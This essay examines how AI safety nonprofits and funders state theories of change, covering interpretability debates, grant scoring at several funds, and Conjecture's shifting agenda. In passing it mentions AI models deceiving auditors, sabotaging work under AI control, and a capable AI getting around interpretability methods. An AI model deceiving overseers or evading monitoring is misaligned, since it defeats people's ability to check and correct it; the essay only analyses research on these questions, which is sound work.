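They also addressed a gap in Timaeus's original theory. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, they wrote, but not what behavior to aim for. Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, could supply that target. In one version, called debate, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides. The founders said debate would be useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training never reaches them, and researchers can start checking on current models whether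 training does reach them.

It is less clear what would count as failure for the whole organization. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the aim as either making progress toward alignment or finding evidence of why it is hard. Proof that a popular method can't work would be useful. But if both outcomes count as success, the result to worry about is an inconclusive one, and the founders set no test for that. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, which measure growth.

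| | What it produces | Who uses it | What they do differently | By when | What would show the plan wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Ranked ideas, then grants and projects | Teams that apply for funding | Start projects that nobody is doing | No set timeline | Not stated for the fund, though analysts try to refute each idea |
| Orthogonal | A goal written in mathematics, then an AI that pursues it | Whoever builds the AI, perhaps with large AI companies | Build a new kind of AI around the goal | Before an unaligned AI ends the world | Not stated |
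| Timaeus | Papers, software, and later evaluation tools | Not named | Stop dangerous capabilities and values from forming | No date for the tools | Few important structures form in phase transitions |
| Resolution | Proofs, experiments and automated research | AI companies | Change how they train models | Before superintelligence, perhaps in a few years | All the bets could fail, but with no stated threshold |

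### What the statements leave out

The most common gap is that founders explain how their work will improve understanding but not how that understanding will lower risk. They are most tempted to stop there in basic research, where it is hard to foresee how a result will be used. Understanding improves safety only if someone acts on it, and that person may be trying to build a more powerful model. Timaeus's founders acknowledged this risk and promised to set up safeguards by the end of their first research sprint.

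Founders also tend not to say who would use their work. A small nonprofit can't change a leading AI model by itself, so most technical theories of change need a developer to adopt the nonprofit's work. For an auditor such as Apollo Research, the obvious first user is the developer whose model it tests. For a mathematical theory of learning, the user might be a training team, a regulator or another researcher, and each would need the work in a different form.

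Founders rarely include dates in their plans, which is understandable because nobody can schedule a discovery. But a date can also mark when to check whether the plan still makes sense. "Before superintelligence" doesn't work for this, because by then it is too late to change course.

The last gap is easy to mistake for detail. The founder lists a dozen ways the work could help, and each sounds reasonable, but nobody traces any of them all the way to lower risk.

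### Nineteen reasons to study the inside of a neural network

Nanda's *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (2022) is the best-known list of this kind. It collects 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, would reduce existential risk. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote the list in one to three hours and called its contents scattered and early-stage. A small discussion group rated the arguments out of ten and gave the highest rating to "a force-multiplier on alignment research", the claim that interpretability helps other alignment work.

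The moderator who promoted the list on the forum had long felt vaguely that interpretability should help, but had found it surprisingly hard to explain how. The following year, the organizer of a workshop for AI researchers prepared an exercise, published as *Impact stories for model internals*, because many participants were excited about the area and needed help thinking through their aims.

In the comments on *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*, Rohin Shah asked how one item on the list, auditing, would save anyone. Nanda was keen on auditing, in which researchers inspect a finished model for signs of deception. Shah argued that an audit changes nothing if the model is fine, and that if the model is deadly, its developer holds it back but a less careful developer releases something similar. Auditing therefore helps mainly if people are still unsure about the danger,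 the audit convinces most of them, and the delay is long enough to matter. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, where it has to remove deception that would otherwise appear. Nanda thought that training against interpretability tools would break them.

Shah added that the probability of each condition matters as well as the number of conditions. A year later he decided that he had undersold auditing. Examining an old route to lower risk had led him to a new one, with its own steps. If rivals know that a developer audits its models thoroughly, they may worry less about a reckless release and feel less need to race.

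Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied to Nanda in 2023 with *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. He first criticized the list, then the case for interpretability in general, and deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would argue over specific points. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with the responses to Segerie from Shah and from Richard Ngo, another researcher. Nanda still thought it better to keep many theories of impact in mind than to work backward from one "specific and fragile theory of change", which is almost exactly the opposite of Orthogonal's advice.

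A researcher who relies on one route to lower risk can waste years if a single step fails. But a list of 19 routes is very hard to refute, because a critic who refutes one still has 18 left to deal with.

The argument remains unsettled, but some researchers have moved to questions that measurements can help answer. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a separate agenda in which researchers, including Nanda, apply simple tools to specific safety problems and use test tasks for feedback, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile published negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts, and given research on them a lower priority. An estimated 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on reverse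 engineering. Researchers can find out this year whether a tool beats a simple alternative on a test task, though that is a much narrower question than whether interpretability reduces existential risk.

### What researchers said when asked

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). In his fourth question, he asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. Interpretability was the most popular answer, with six people in favor and two against. McLean gave seven ways it might help, including auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and working out what went wrong after an accident.

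Some people had a definite path in mind. Evan Hubinger thought deception was the main danger to test for and that only interpretability could rule it out completely. A reliable way to rule out deception from behavior alone would undermine his case. Ajeya Cotra, asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, imagined tests on current models that show a trend toward danger a few generations ahead. The developer would then have time to improve its security and warn the government and other developers, and ideally would already have written down what it would do. She specified who would act and what they would do, with a warning sign rather than a date as the trigger.

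Ngo deliberately declined to give a theory of change for good basic science, which is different from giving a muddled one. "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to", he told McLean, because he thought it was almost axiomatic that understanding things helps, in ways nobody can predict. He pointed to the history of science, in which plans constantly fail and people stumble on discoveries.

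Cotra offered an analogy that comes closer to explaining how better understanding would lower risk. In it, cars are driving through fog toward spikes and a cliff, with piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster toward the gold, but she would clear it anyway, because otherwise they will hit the spikes or go over the cliff. The analogy depends on drivers turning when they see the cliff. AI companies might see the danger and continue because their rivals do, in which case better understanding would help less than she hoped.

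The interviews can't show how common clear theories are. McLean chose people partly for seniority and variety of opinion, changed the questions as he went along, and warned that he counted a view only if an interviewee brought it up. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older group whose outlook is close to Orthogonal's. A few interviewees objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact.

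### One-sentence theories

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalog of research agendas, covers far more of the field in much less depth. Most entries have a line for the theory of change. Of the 31 agendas from iterative alignment to causal abstractions, 16 have a one-sentence theory, eight have a longer one, and seven have none of their own. Six of those seven are methods of adjusting a model's training or outputs, and they share a general statement made up largely of assumptions, such as that alignment is a superficial feature. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), on the project's website, repeats that statement under one of the six.

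The seventh is AI control, which studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it. Its entry states no theory of change, but the description makes the purpose fairly obvious, so the lack of a stated theory doesn't prove that researchers don't have one.

A short entry can still be specific. The sentence on data filtering contains a testable claim, that a model can't learn dangerous information if developers remove it from the training data. The sentence on "model psychopathology", the study of strange behavior in language models, gives a good theory of how these models generalize as the final result but doesn't specify who would use it.

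None of the 24 individual theories includes a date or names a particular body that would have to adopt the method. More than half describe what "we" could do, such as erase dangerous knowledge or check a model's reasoning. "We" could mean the researchers, the AI companies or humanity, and only the companies can do most of these things to a leading model.

Arb Research's staff wrote these summaries, called themselves non-specialists, and spent about two hours on each entry, so some researchers would no doubt give better answers. New nonprofits also don't seem to be the only organizations with gaps, since the entry for OpenAI's public alignment agenda is "None".

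## How funders read and used these theories

Several AI safety funders have published what they look for in an application, so we can partly trace how a theory of change affects a grant decision. It is much harder to find out how often funders reject an applicant because its theory of change is vague.

### From a theory to a score

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) pays for technical research, policy work and training. *Our grantmaking process* lists theory of change first among the fund's criteria. The grantmakers are most excited about applicants with "a concrete vision in mind" for how their work can reduce AI risk, but they will still fund a project they think good enough "even if the case for impact is more vague". The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023), has the same wording, so the fund has allowed this exception from the start.

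Each application goes to one grantmaker, the principal investigator, who writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. The fund then invites its other managers to read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. It approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which it says is somewhere between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost all approved applications get through.

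Each manager gives one score that reflects the theory of change, the applicant's track record, what funders would learn from the grant, and whether the work might speed up AI progress. The score therefore doesn't show how much the theory of change contributed. A precise plan from an unknown founder and a vague one from a respected researcher could both average 2.8. The scores also aren't fully independent, because the other managers can read the principal investigator's opinion before giving their own scores.

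Averaging also favors agreement. An application that all three managers score at 3 beats one that two managers score at 5 and the third at −3, which averages 2.3. This is slightly odd for a fund that wants to back long shots, though the manager who gave −3 may have spotted a danger the others missed.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which shared managers with the ARM Fund, used the same scale. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and 2026, when its parent organization, EA Funds, announced that it was closing. Its funding threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. The fund could therefore have approved an application that averaged 2.6 in an earlier year and rejected it after the increase, even if the theory of change was the same.

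### Reasons for rejection

A reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund's managers for their most common reasons for rejecting applications. One manager said that, apart from obvious misfits, most rejected projects wouldn't be valuable enough for the long-term future even if done well, and that less often there was too little evidence that the applicants would do them well. The manager then gave eight more specific reasons.

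| Reason for rejection | What the manager doubted |
|---|---|
| The project would help in the medium term only | The theory: its final result |
| The research question doesn't seem important | The theory: whether an answer would help |
| The method is a poor way to answer the question | The theory: whether the work would produce the output |
| The real bottleneck lies elsewhere | The theory: whether solving this problem would help |
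| The intended audience wouldn't receive the writing well | The theory: whether others would respond |
| The project needs exceptional execution, and the applicant has no track record or trusted references | The people |
| The applicant's earlier research on similar topics wasn't very good | The people |
| Several people reported bad experiences with the applicant | The people |

None of these reasons is that the manager couldn't tell how the work was supposed to help. The first five are mostly complaints about clear theories that the manager found implausible, since a grantmaker has to understand a proposal before deciding that the real bottleneck lies elsewhere. The vague applications may have been rejected on more general grounds, as the manager added that the verdict was often just that a project could be good but wasn't as good as others.

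In late 2023 the fund also published descriptions of ten applications close to its threshold that it would have funded if it had had more money, with details changed to protect the applicants. One applicant wanted $30,000 for a report that would persuade investors in technology firms and chipmakers to push those companies toward better safety policies. This is a fairly complete theory of change, since it specifies who would read the report and what they would do. Another applicant wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research connecting singular learning theory with other ideas about how models learn, and the description doesn't mention anyone who would use the results.

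The fund described the applicant's experience or earlier work in all ten summaries on the list, but did not name a user for any of the five technical research projects. It wrote the summaries for donors, and the applications may have included more detail. Still, the fund apparently thought donors would want to know who the applicants were and didn't need the later links in their theories of change.

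A later list mixed narrowly accepted applications with narrowly rejected ones without labeling them, and a reader complained about this. One of the managers had already said that applications just above the threshold looked much like those just below it. A founder could learn from these lists roughly how good an application had to be, but not whether a clearer theory would have changed the decision.

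### What larger funders asked for

Coefficient Giving ran an open call for AI governance proposals until January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* again lists theory of change first, this time among six considerations. The funder wanted to know whether a project had a plausible strategy for making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the activities the grant would pay for. An applicant could fail on the activities alone, for example by making an excellent case for auditing AI models but requesting money for a conference that didn't follow from that case.

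Neither question is about what would show the theory to be wrong, though Coefficient's advice on research projects came closer. Coefficient wanted applicants to have a specific audience in mind, and suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. If no finding would change what anyone does, the project probably isn't worth funding. A founder can check this before doing any research.

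Coefficient also discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad or multifaceted objectives, and preferred that new organizations start with a focused mission. This is a sensible precaution against vagueness, because a group needs a theory of change for each of its objectives. Coefficient judged applications "holistically", though, and published no weights for its criteria. It expected so many initial applications that it planned to give no feedback on most of them. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and Coefficient would consider renewing it after seeing more evidence of success. It did not define success in general terms, which would have been difficult for a call that covered work ranging from legal research to training programs.

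The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps Jaan Tallinn and other donors decide where to give, used to ask for much less. Its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, gave applicants one to three sentences, and at most 1,000 characters, to explain how their work would improve humanity's long-term prospects and how the requested money fitted in. Applicants still had room to be specific. The invented detector group's testable theory takes about 800 characters, although it needs seven sentences.

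When Coefficient Giving (2026) opened a call on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, David Reinstein asked how much of the theory of change had to fit into 2,000 characters and how much could wait until later. A founder with little room may reasonably use it for credentials, because they take fewer words than a chain of causes.

Government funders ask for something similar in different words. In one program offering grants of £50,000 to £200,000, Britain's AI Security Institute wanted proposals to show "clear pathways to impact."

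### Two donors who published their reasoning

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on recommenders, who read the applications and advise on how to divide the money. It planned to have six recommenders for its 2026 main track of $10–20 million (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who had been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still had to use heuristics because he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application.

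Mowshowitz published his conclusions as three levels of confidence and did not rank the organizations. A low level often meant that he hadn't had time to find out more, but readers would have taken a low ranking as a judgment on the organization. He also told donors to use their own theory of impact instead of his when they disagreed with him about which strategies work.

Mowshowitz was much less keen on making applicants explain themselves. He thought that people who constantly have to make their work legible do worse work, and he recommended unconditional grants to individuals whom a donor trusts. Conjecture, an AI safety company, also came to regret writing for funders. Mowshowitz also argued that big funders have probably already paid for the best legible projects, so a small donor can do more good by backing somebody whose work is hard for outsiders to judge but familiar to the donor.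 This is good advice for donors who know more than the big funders, but a donor who wrongly believes that is taking a risk by following it.

Michael Dickens, an individual donor, wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that he reviewed AI policy groups himself because he didn't trust any grantmaker enough to follow its advice. He wrote of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress, "I don't have a good understanding of what AI Policy Network does". He called Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, "pretty opaque about what they do", and asked separately how cost-effective its advocacy was, how far he agreed with its policy goals and how much he should trust it.

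Dickens understood what the Existential Risk Observatory does, which is to write media articles and policy proposals from the Netherlands. The year before, he had objected that Dutch policy would have little effect on the risk and that a Dutch group would have little influence in the United States. He became less worried after giving more weight to its articles in international media. An organization can answer this kind of objection with evidence because the donor has said which step they doubt, but when a donor doesn't understand what it does, it can only offer a better explanation.

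One donor planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. He didn't expect the plan to work, but he wrote that no plan for preventing extinction looked feasible to him, and he thought this one was the least bad. He believed most of the value came from a small chance that the protests would grow a lot. They had produced no big visible effects in the previous year, but he had expected that, so he treated it as only weak evidence against them. The theory had a low probability of success, but it was clear enough for a donor to learn something from a bad year.

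He also considered how easy the work was to evaluate. He liked the group's lobbyist partly because the lobbying was straightforwardly about extinction, whereas he found some other groups' political maneuvering hard to judge. The maneuvering might work better, but a donor outside Washington would struggle to tell whether it did.

### The attempt at a GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell recommends charities, mostly in global health, after estimating how much good they do per dollar. The Manifund project *GiveWell for AI safety* set out to make similar estimates for further donations to AI safety groups. It listed thirteen nonprofits, six of which were publicly seeking donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. It didn't rank these six because its author was "pretty unsure" how to.

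The project took twenty hours, very little time for such a large field, and the author expected to write something quite different after a hundred. More time wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because sorting organizations by theory of change only shows what kind of help each one offers, such as a new alignment technique or a check before release. Ranking them also requires some idea of how likely each link in the theory is to hold and how much the final result would reduce risk. The author mentioned long feedback loops and high downside risks as obvious obstacles to estimating these for AI safety.

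Donors also had to work out why other funders hadn't supported a group. Open Philanthropy, for example, might have found a serious flaw, or the group might never have applied. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. The Manifund author wanted to know why Timaeus had received money and the others hadn't, but Open Philanthropy had not published enough of its reasoning to show this.

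Manifund didn't have the staff to evaluate every organization, so one proposal was to collect expert opinions instead. One idea was to let experts anonymously click buttons such as "Right idea, wrong team" and "Low-probability, high-upside bet: support". These would separate doubts about the people from doubts about the plan. A button for "I can't tell how this would help" would also have been useful.

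### The complaint about funders' own criteria

Five funders turned down applications from the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for legislation in Washington. Its director said he didn't know "what criteria or measurement system they're using", as *GiveWell for AI safety* reported. He asked how many meetings with congressional officials or edits to bills a funder would expect for $2 million.

The replies he received had little to do with unclear theories. Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. Longview said it had more promising policy groups than its donors could fund. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the group might blur its message about extinction to gain influence, while another thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing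 Fund relied mostly on what people in Washington said. Only the objection to advocacy in general was clearly about the theory, and making the same plan more precise wouldn't have answered it.

The director wanted funders to use written scoring rubrics, which he had used for five years while helping run grant competitions for homelessness services. Under those rubrics, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He also searched the professional profiles of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions and found none who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One of the institutions employed someone with a decade of such experience, but in its nuclear security program. The search does not establish that this lack of experience made the teams' decisions worse. The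 director also had a stake in the question, since his organization had run out of money.

His rubrics would be harder to use in AI safety than he suggested. An apartment is a large part of what a homeless person needs, so counting apartments measures something close to the final result. But a lobbying group can hold fifty meetings whether or not its theory is right, so points for meetings would mostly reward effort. He answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule a misleading total if they wrote down why. Writing down the reason would at least make them state what they had based the decision on.

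He argued more convincingly that the usual complaint about founders also applied to funders, who had spent heavily on governance research without a good account of who was supposed to read the papers, why those people would act differently, or how that would prevent a catastrophe. Founders leave out the same steps, and a funder that doesn't know them will have trouble asking for them.

One grantmaker who replied feared that groups would chase published targets, for instance by filling their calendars with pointless meetings. That fear is reasonable when the targets are outputs. A Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that the Long-Term Future Fund deliberately included people with different principles. The manager's doubt was mistaken, since the director could point to several foundations with published rubrics.

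Another manager at the fund once liked the idea of measuring grants in micro-dooms, each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment. The director still preferred a rough number with honest error bars. A funder could use it to notice that two of its grants rest on very different assumptions, but the number would be no more reliable than the guess about the last link in the theory of change.

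Coefficient and the ARM Fund both publish criteria, but they don't say how much each criterion counts or what a weak answer looks like. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the departing chair wrote that the community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund was operating.

The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to be more open. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with examples of what it funded and why. Examples of rejected theories would be even more useful to founders, though harder to publish without embarrassing anyone. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the organization's evaluation of the old fund can't be relied on for the new one because the scope and team have changed, so donors will have to judge the new fund from scratch.

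### How a vague theory can still win money

Funders in this field often back a person more than a project. The manager who listed the reasons for rejection also said that paying a smart person to find out whether AI safety suits them is a very good use of money, because if it does, the funder has in a sense paid for a lifetime of research. Under this theory of change, which is the funder's own, the project mainly tests the applicant, so it doesn't matter much if the applicant is vague about how the project would reduce risk. The argument is weaker when the same person founds an organization and hires ten others to work on that project.

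Funders also make grants to learn whether something works. The ARM Fund's team was the first to support Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical of popular communication. It made the grant partly to see whether the approach could have an impact. The videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of new people, and the team considers this one of its better grants. Those numbers are good evidence that the videos find an audience, but they don't show what the viewers did next.

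Hits-based giving can make funders too tolerant of vague theories. A long shot can still have a clear theory, as in the ARM Fund's own example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but might adopt. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to return little or nothing. A funder with that expectation learns little from a single failure, and even less if the grantee never said which step in its theory was supposed to work.

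Once an organization has some money, funders may rely on its reputation instead of a theory of change. Mowshowitz advises donors not to make people prove their cost-effectiveness every year, and to presume that someone who has earned their trust has good reasons for the next project. Dickens gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a "stable preference bonus" because he had liked it for ten years. Past success is evidence about a team, but weaker evidence about a new plan. Coefficient Giving limits this problem by expecting groups that want unrestricted money to continue work close to what has already succeeded, and by asking those with different plans to apply for a project grant.

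A funder may renew a grant because the organization has produced good papers and hired more staff. This confirms that it can produce outputs, but its explanation of how those outputs would lead to the intended impact can remain as vague as it was in the first application.

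## How unclear theories let research agendas drift

Research organizations often change what they work on, and in a field as young as AI safety they probably should. But outsiders learn little from a change unless someone records why the old work stopped. An agenda drifts when it changes with no record of which assumption failed, and a vague theory of change makes such drift easy.

Suppose a group announces that it will study how language models store facts because this should make AI easier to align, but it doesn't predict what it will find or how anyone will use the findings. It publishes four papers in its first year, and all four count as progress because any discovery about how models store facts fits the plan. The staff worked long hours and the papers had many readers, so the next grant application is easy to write. Then somebody has a more exciting idea about training methods, and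 the group switches to that. The new idea should also make AI easier to align, so the group doesn't have to change its stated mission. When a donor asks a year later what was wrong with the old agenda, nobody knows. Models may not store facts in a form that people can read, developers may have had no use for the results, or the group may have been close to a breakthrough.

Drift mainly hurts people outside the group. Another team considering the old agenda can't tell whether to avoid it, and a funder can't tell whether the group knows when to stop. The group itself may be no worse off, since its new idea could be better.

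Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, is a useful case for checking whether unclear theories let research agendas drift, because its founders published their plans, their assessment of the results and several later changes of direction. It is probably a mild case for the same reason, since outsiders have very little to study when an organization drifts without writing anything down.

### Three directions without expected results

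Conjecture launched in April 2022 as a for-profit start-up with venture capital. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, expected products to help them raise money quickly while keeping complete control of the company and giving researchers years of security. That is a fairly clear theory of how to pay for the work. For the research itself, they listed three initial directions, with a "what" and a "why" for each.

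| Direction | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New frames for language models | Treat models like GPT as simulators of many characters and processes, instead of as agents with goals | Raise different questions about alignment, and help predict how larger models will affect AI development |
| Scalable interpretability | Study the inside of models with methods that still work at many billions of parameters | Provide tools for carrying out alignment proposals, and make conceptual problems concrete |
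| History and philosophy of alignment | Map the different approaches, translate between them and revisit ideas that people abandoned too soon | Help the field become more varied while staying productive |

These are sensible reasons, but it is hard to think of competent work that wouldn't satisfy them. Any decent essay on simulators will raise different questions about alignment. The reason for the interpretability work is the most definite, since one could check whether a tool helps somebody carry out an alignment proposal. But the founders didn't name a proposal or anyone who would carry it out. They also didn't say what results would lead them to drop a direction. They did warn that the agenda was "still actively evolving", which counts in their favor later.

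### What the founders thought after eight months

In a November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture's founders admitted that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" (Conjecture, 2022). Many of the staff had never worked harder, and the founders warned that it is easy to measure progress by effort.

The interpretability team had suggested analyzing neural networks by polytopes (geometric regions of a network's activity) instead of by single neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the team found that this happened less with polytopes. But the founders saw no clear way to interpret a network better with the idea, and they rated its current practical value as negligible. They also thought the team had spent too long polishing the paper.

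The post on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models didn't find it helpful. The founders regretted spending months on one main output instead of running short projects to settle disagreements between researchers. The historical and philosophical work had clarified the company's strategy, but the founders thought it had mostly drawn attention to the hard problem without making progress on it.

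They were more hopeful about a later post on mode collapse, where a model's answers become less varied after further training. That post needed a correction, because the model had not received the kind of training that people had assumed. This is somewhat encouraging, since the post's claim about a particular model was definite enough for readers to find the mistake. They could not have corrected a post that only offered a new way of looking at things.

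By its founders' own account, Conjecture had put too much work into outputs that were polished or popular but did little for alignment. The founders noticed this within eight months and said so publicly, which is good evidence that a vague theory of change doesn't have to hide failure for long. When Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted the retrospective on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Ben Pace praised them for distinguishing outputs they were glad to have released from progress on alignment. Neel Nanda, who compiled the long list of reasons for studying interpretability, praised their candor and agreed that the company hadn't yet done anything that addressed the core of the problem.

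The founders were less clear about why the work had fallen short. They measured themselves against "p(Doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and concluded that they hadn't done enough. That was honest, but hardly any organization could pass this test after eight months, even one whose agenda would succeed ten years later. Failing it gave them almost no evidence about which agenda to drop. They didn't choose between three possible explanations: polytopes were the wrong unit of analysis, polytopes were the right unit but too awkward to use, or the team needed more time.

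They said they concentrated on a single agenda because they didn't have the funding for a larger portfolio of bets, which they still thought would give the best chance of success. A lack of funding is a good reason to cut projects, but it doesn't explain which ones to cut. It is also a rival explanation for the change of agenda, since a company with a very clear theory of change would have had to economize too.

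The founders gave better reasons for changing their minds about coordination with other groups, stating both what they had believed and what they had observed. At first they doubted that it was practical. Then they found that other alignment labs were more eager to coordinate than they had expected, and that many machine learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for working on alignment. Pace thought the little he had seen of their coordination efforts seemed a bit misguided and harmful, because it put friendliness ahead of frank criticism.

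The company's policy on infohazards (information that could be dangerous if it spread) was the easiest part of its work to judge, because the founders had said what they wanted other organizations to do, although not by when. They had published the policy partly to encourage others to adopt something similar. By November no other organization had publicly committed to such a policy, and the founders knew of only one that had privately adopted one.

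They also regretted spending a few months making their research more legible to funders, which slowed the work and brought in less money than they had hoped. Polishing a paper is different from making its purpose testable, so their experience doesn't show that founders should spend less time explaining themselves. Somebody at Conjecture could have written down in an afternoon what researchers were supposed to be able to do with polytopes, and that would probably have been more useful to a funder than another round of editing.

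### What "new affordances" would have caught

The founders wrote that the clearest signal of progress in interpretability was new affordances, meaning "concrete things we can do differently now" because of a result. New affordances are a much better measure than the probability of catastrophe because a team can check for them within months.

If the founders had used this measure from the start, they would have asked what a researcher could do with polytopes but not with neurons, such as removing one behavior from a model while leaving the others alone. If nobody could think of anything, the team might still have explored the idea for a few weeks, but it would have had a strong reason not to spend months on a paper. For the simulators work, they could have looked for a prediction about a language model's behavior that other views get wrong, and then tested it. The measure might not have prevented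 either project from starting, but it would probably have shortened both.

It would have been unfair to some of their other work, such as the interpretability team's post on how a capable AI might get around future interpretability methods. Such a warning doesn't let anyone do anything new, but it could stop a developer from trusting a tool too much. The founders criticized the post for addressing conceptual problems rather than technical ones, which seems harsh if the warning was correct. Slow research is another difficulty. Alex Flint, commenting on the retrospective, thought that people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done so by staring at the problem for a long time, and asked how the company decided what to work on in each two-week sprint.

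The measure also covers only the output, so the founders would still have needed to say who would use a new method and how that would lower risk.

### Refine's score of zero

Conjecture's early work had its clearest target in Refine, an incubator for alignment researchers. Adam Shimi, who managed it, wanted to produce researchers with their own radically different agendas rather than people who would extend an established approach. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he judged that none of the five participants in the first cohort had met this target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first.

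He could easily have presented the program as a success. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Every participant said they would highly recommend the program and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Without the original target, he would have reported these as the results, and Refine might well have run again.

Shimi also tried to work out why it had missed its goal. He had advertised in places where people already interested in AI safety and effective altruism gather, so he was unlikely to get a linguist or a sociologist. Most of the participants he picked were fairly well suited to independent research, but each lacked something. He had taught mainly by discussing two of his own ideas and giving feedback, and he now thought participants should have started by attacking existing models of the alignment problem and writing out a theory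 of change. In Rogers's terms, these are all implementation failures, which he could have fixed in a second cohort.

He also doubted the theory itself. He decided that training people to invent new agendas leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. That might be right if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he thought time was short and he had ideas. Other programs had also started offering some of what Refine was meant to provide. This is a good record of a decision to stop, because another founder can disagree with one reason and still accept the rest.

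The score is weaker evidence than it looks. A well-run program that turned one participant in ten into a researcher with a radically different agenda would still produce none from a group of five 59 percent of the time. If it succeeded with half of its participants, that would happen only 3 percent of the time. A score of zero is therefore strong evidence against a very high success rate for Refine, but very weak evidence against a modest one. Shimi didn't say what success rate he had expected, so readers can't tell how bad the result was.

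### Cognitive emulation and the software roadmap

In the November retrospective, the founders promised a post explaining how interpretability, language models, epistemology and research tools would fit together. Three months later they announced a new primary agenda, described in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The company would try to build AI systems that solve problems by steps resembling human reasoning and are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would keep track of every part they didn't understand and use as few of those parts as possible. The systems would have roughly human abilities and predictable limits. People could then use them to speed up research on full alignment.

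The announcement doesn't mention polytopes or simulators, so it doesn't explain what the company had learned from them that made the new agenda look better. The founders withheld technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. They also suggested a litmus test, which was that replacing the people in any system with cognitive emulations shouldn't drastically change how the system behaves. Somebody could try this on a small scale, say by replacing one clerk in an office, but it would only test whether the company had built what it intended, not whether anyone else would switch to an approach that the founders admitted was slower.

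Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one wrote that, unless there was a secret idea behind it, the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Another asked for a concrete research path. A third thought less of Conjecture's prospects than before, because its earlier work on interpretability and simulators could help other groups, while cognitive emulation would matter only if the company were extraordinarily successful. Somebody replied that research is often neglected because it is likely to be either very successful or worthless. That is the usual argument for hits-based research, and an organization can make it while still saying in advance what would count as failure.

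One commenter asked whether users would prefer cognitive emulation to ordinary AI, or whether lawmakers would have to ban ordinary AI. These are different theories of change for the same agenda, since the first requires a better product and the second a political campaign.

A year later the company had chosen the first. In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that it was "all in" on cognitive emulation and already had enterprise customers, who wanted software that reliably did what they told it to. He also narrowed the technical goal from alignment to control, meaning AI that does exactly what people tell it to do. The company's broad purpose was still to make the future go well for everybody. This change fits the pattern of drift, though Leahy was open about it and explained that nobody had a solution to alignment.

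He also made the unusually bold claim that a cognitive emulation able to do a task once could do it any number of times without fault. This is easy to test, because a single failure in a thousand attempts would refute it. But the post contained no test results, and even perfect reliability at office work would fall far short of preventing a catastrophe.

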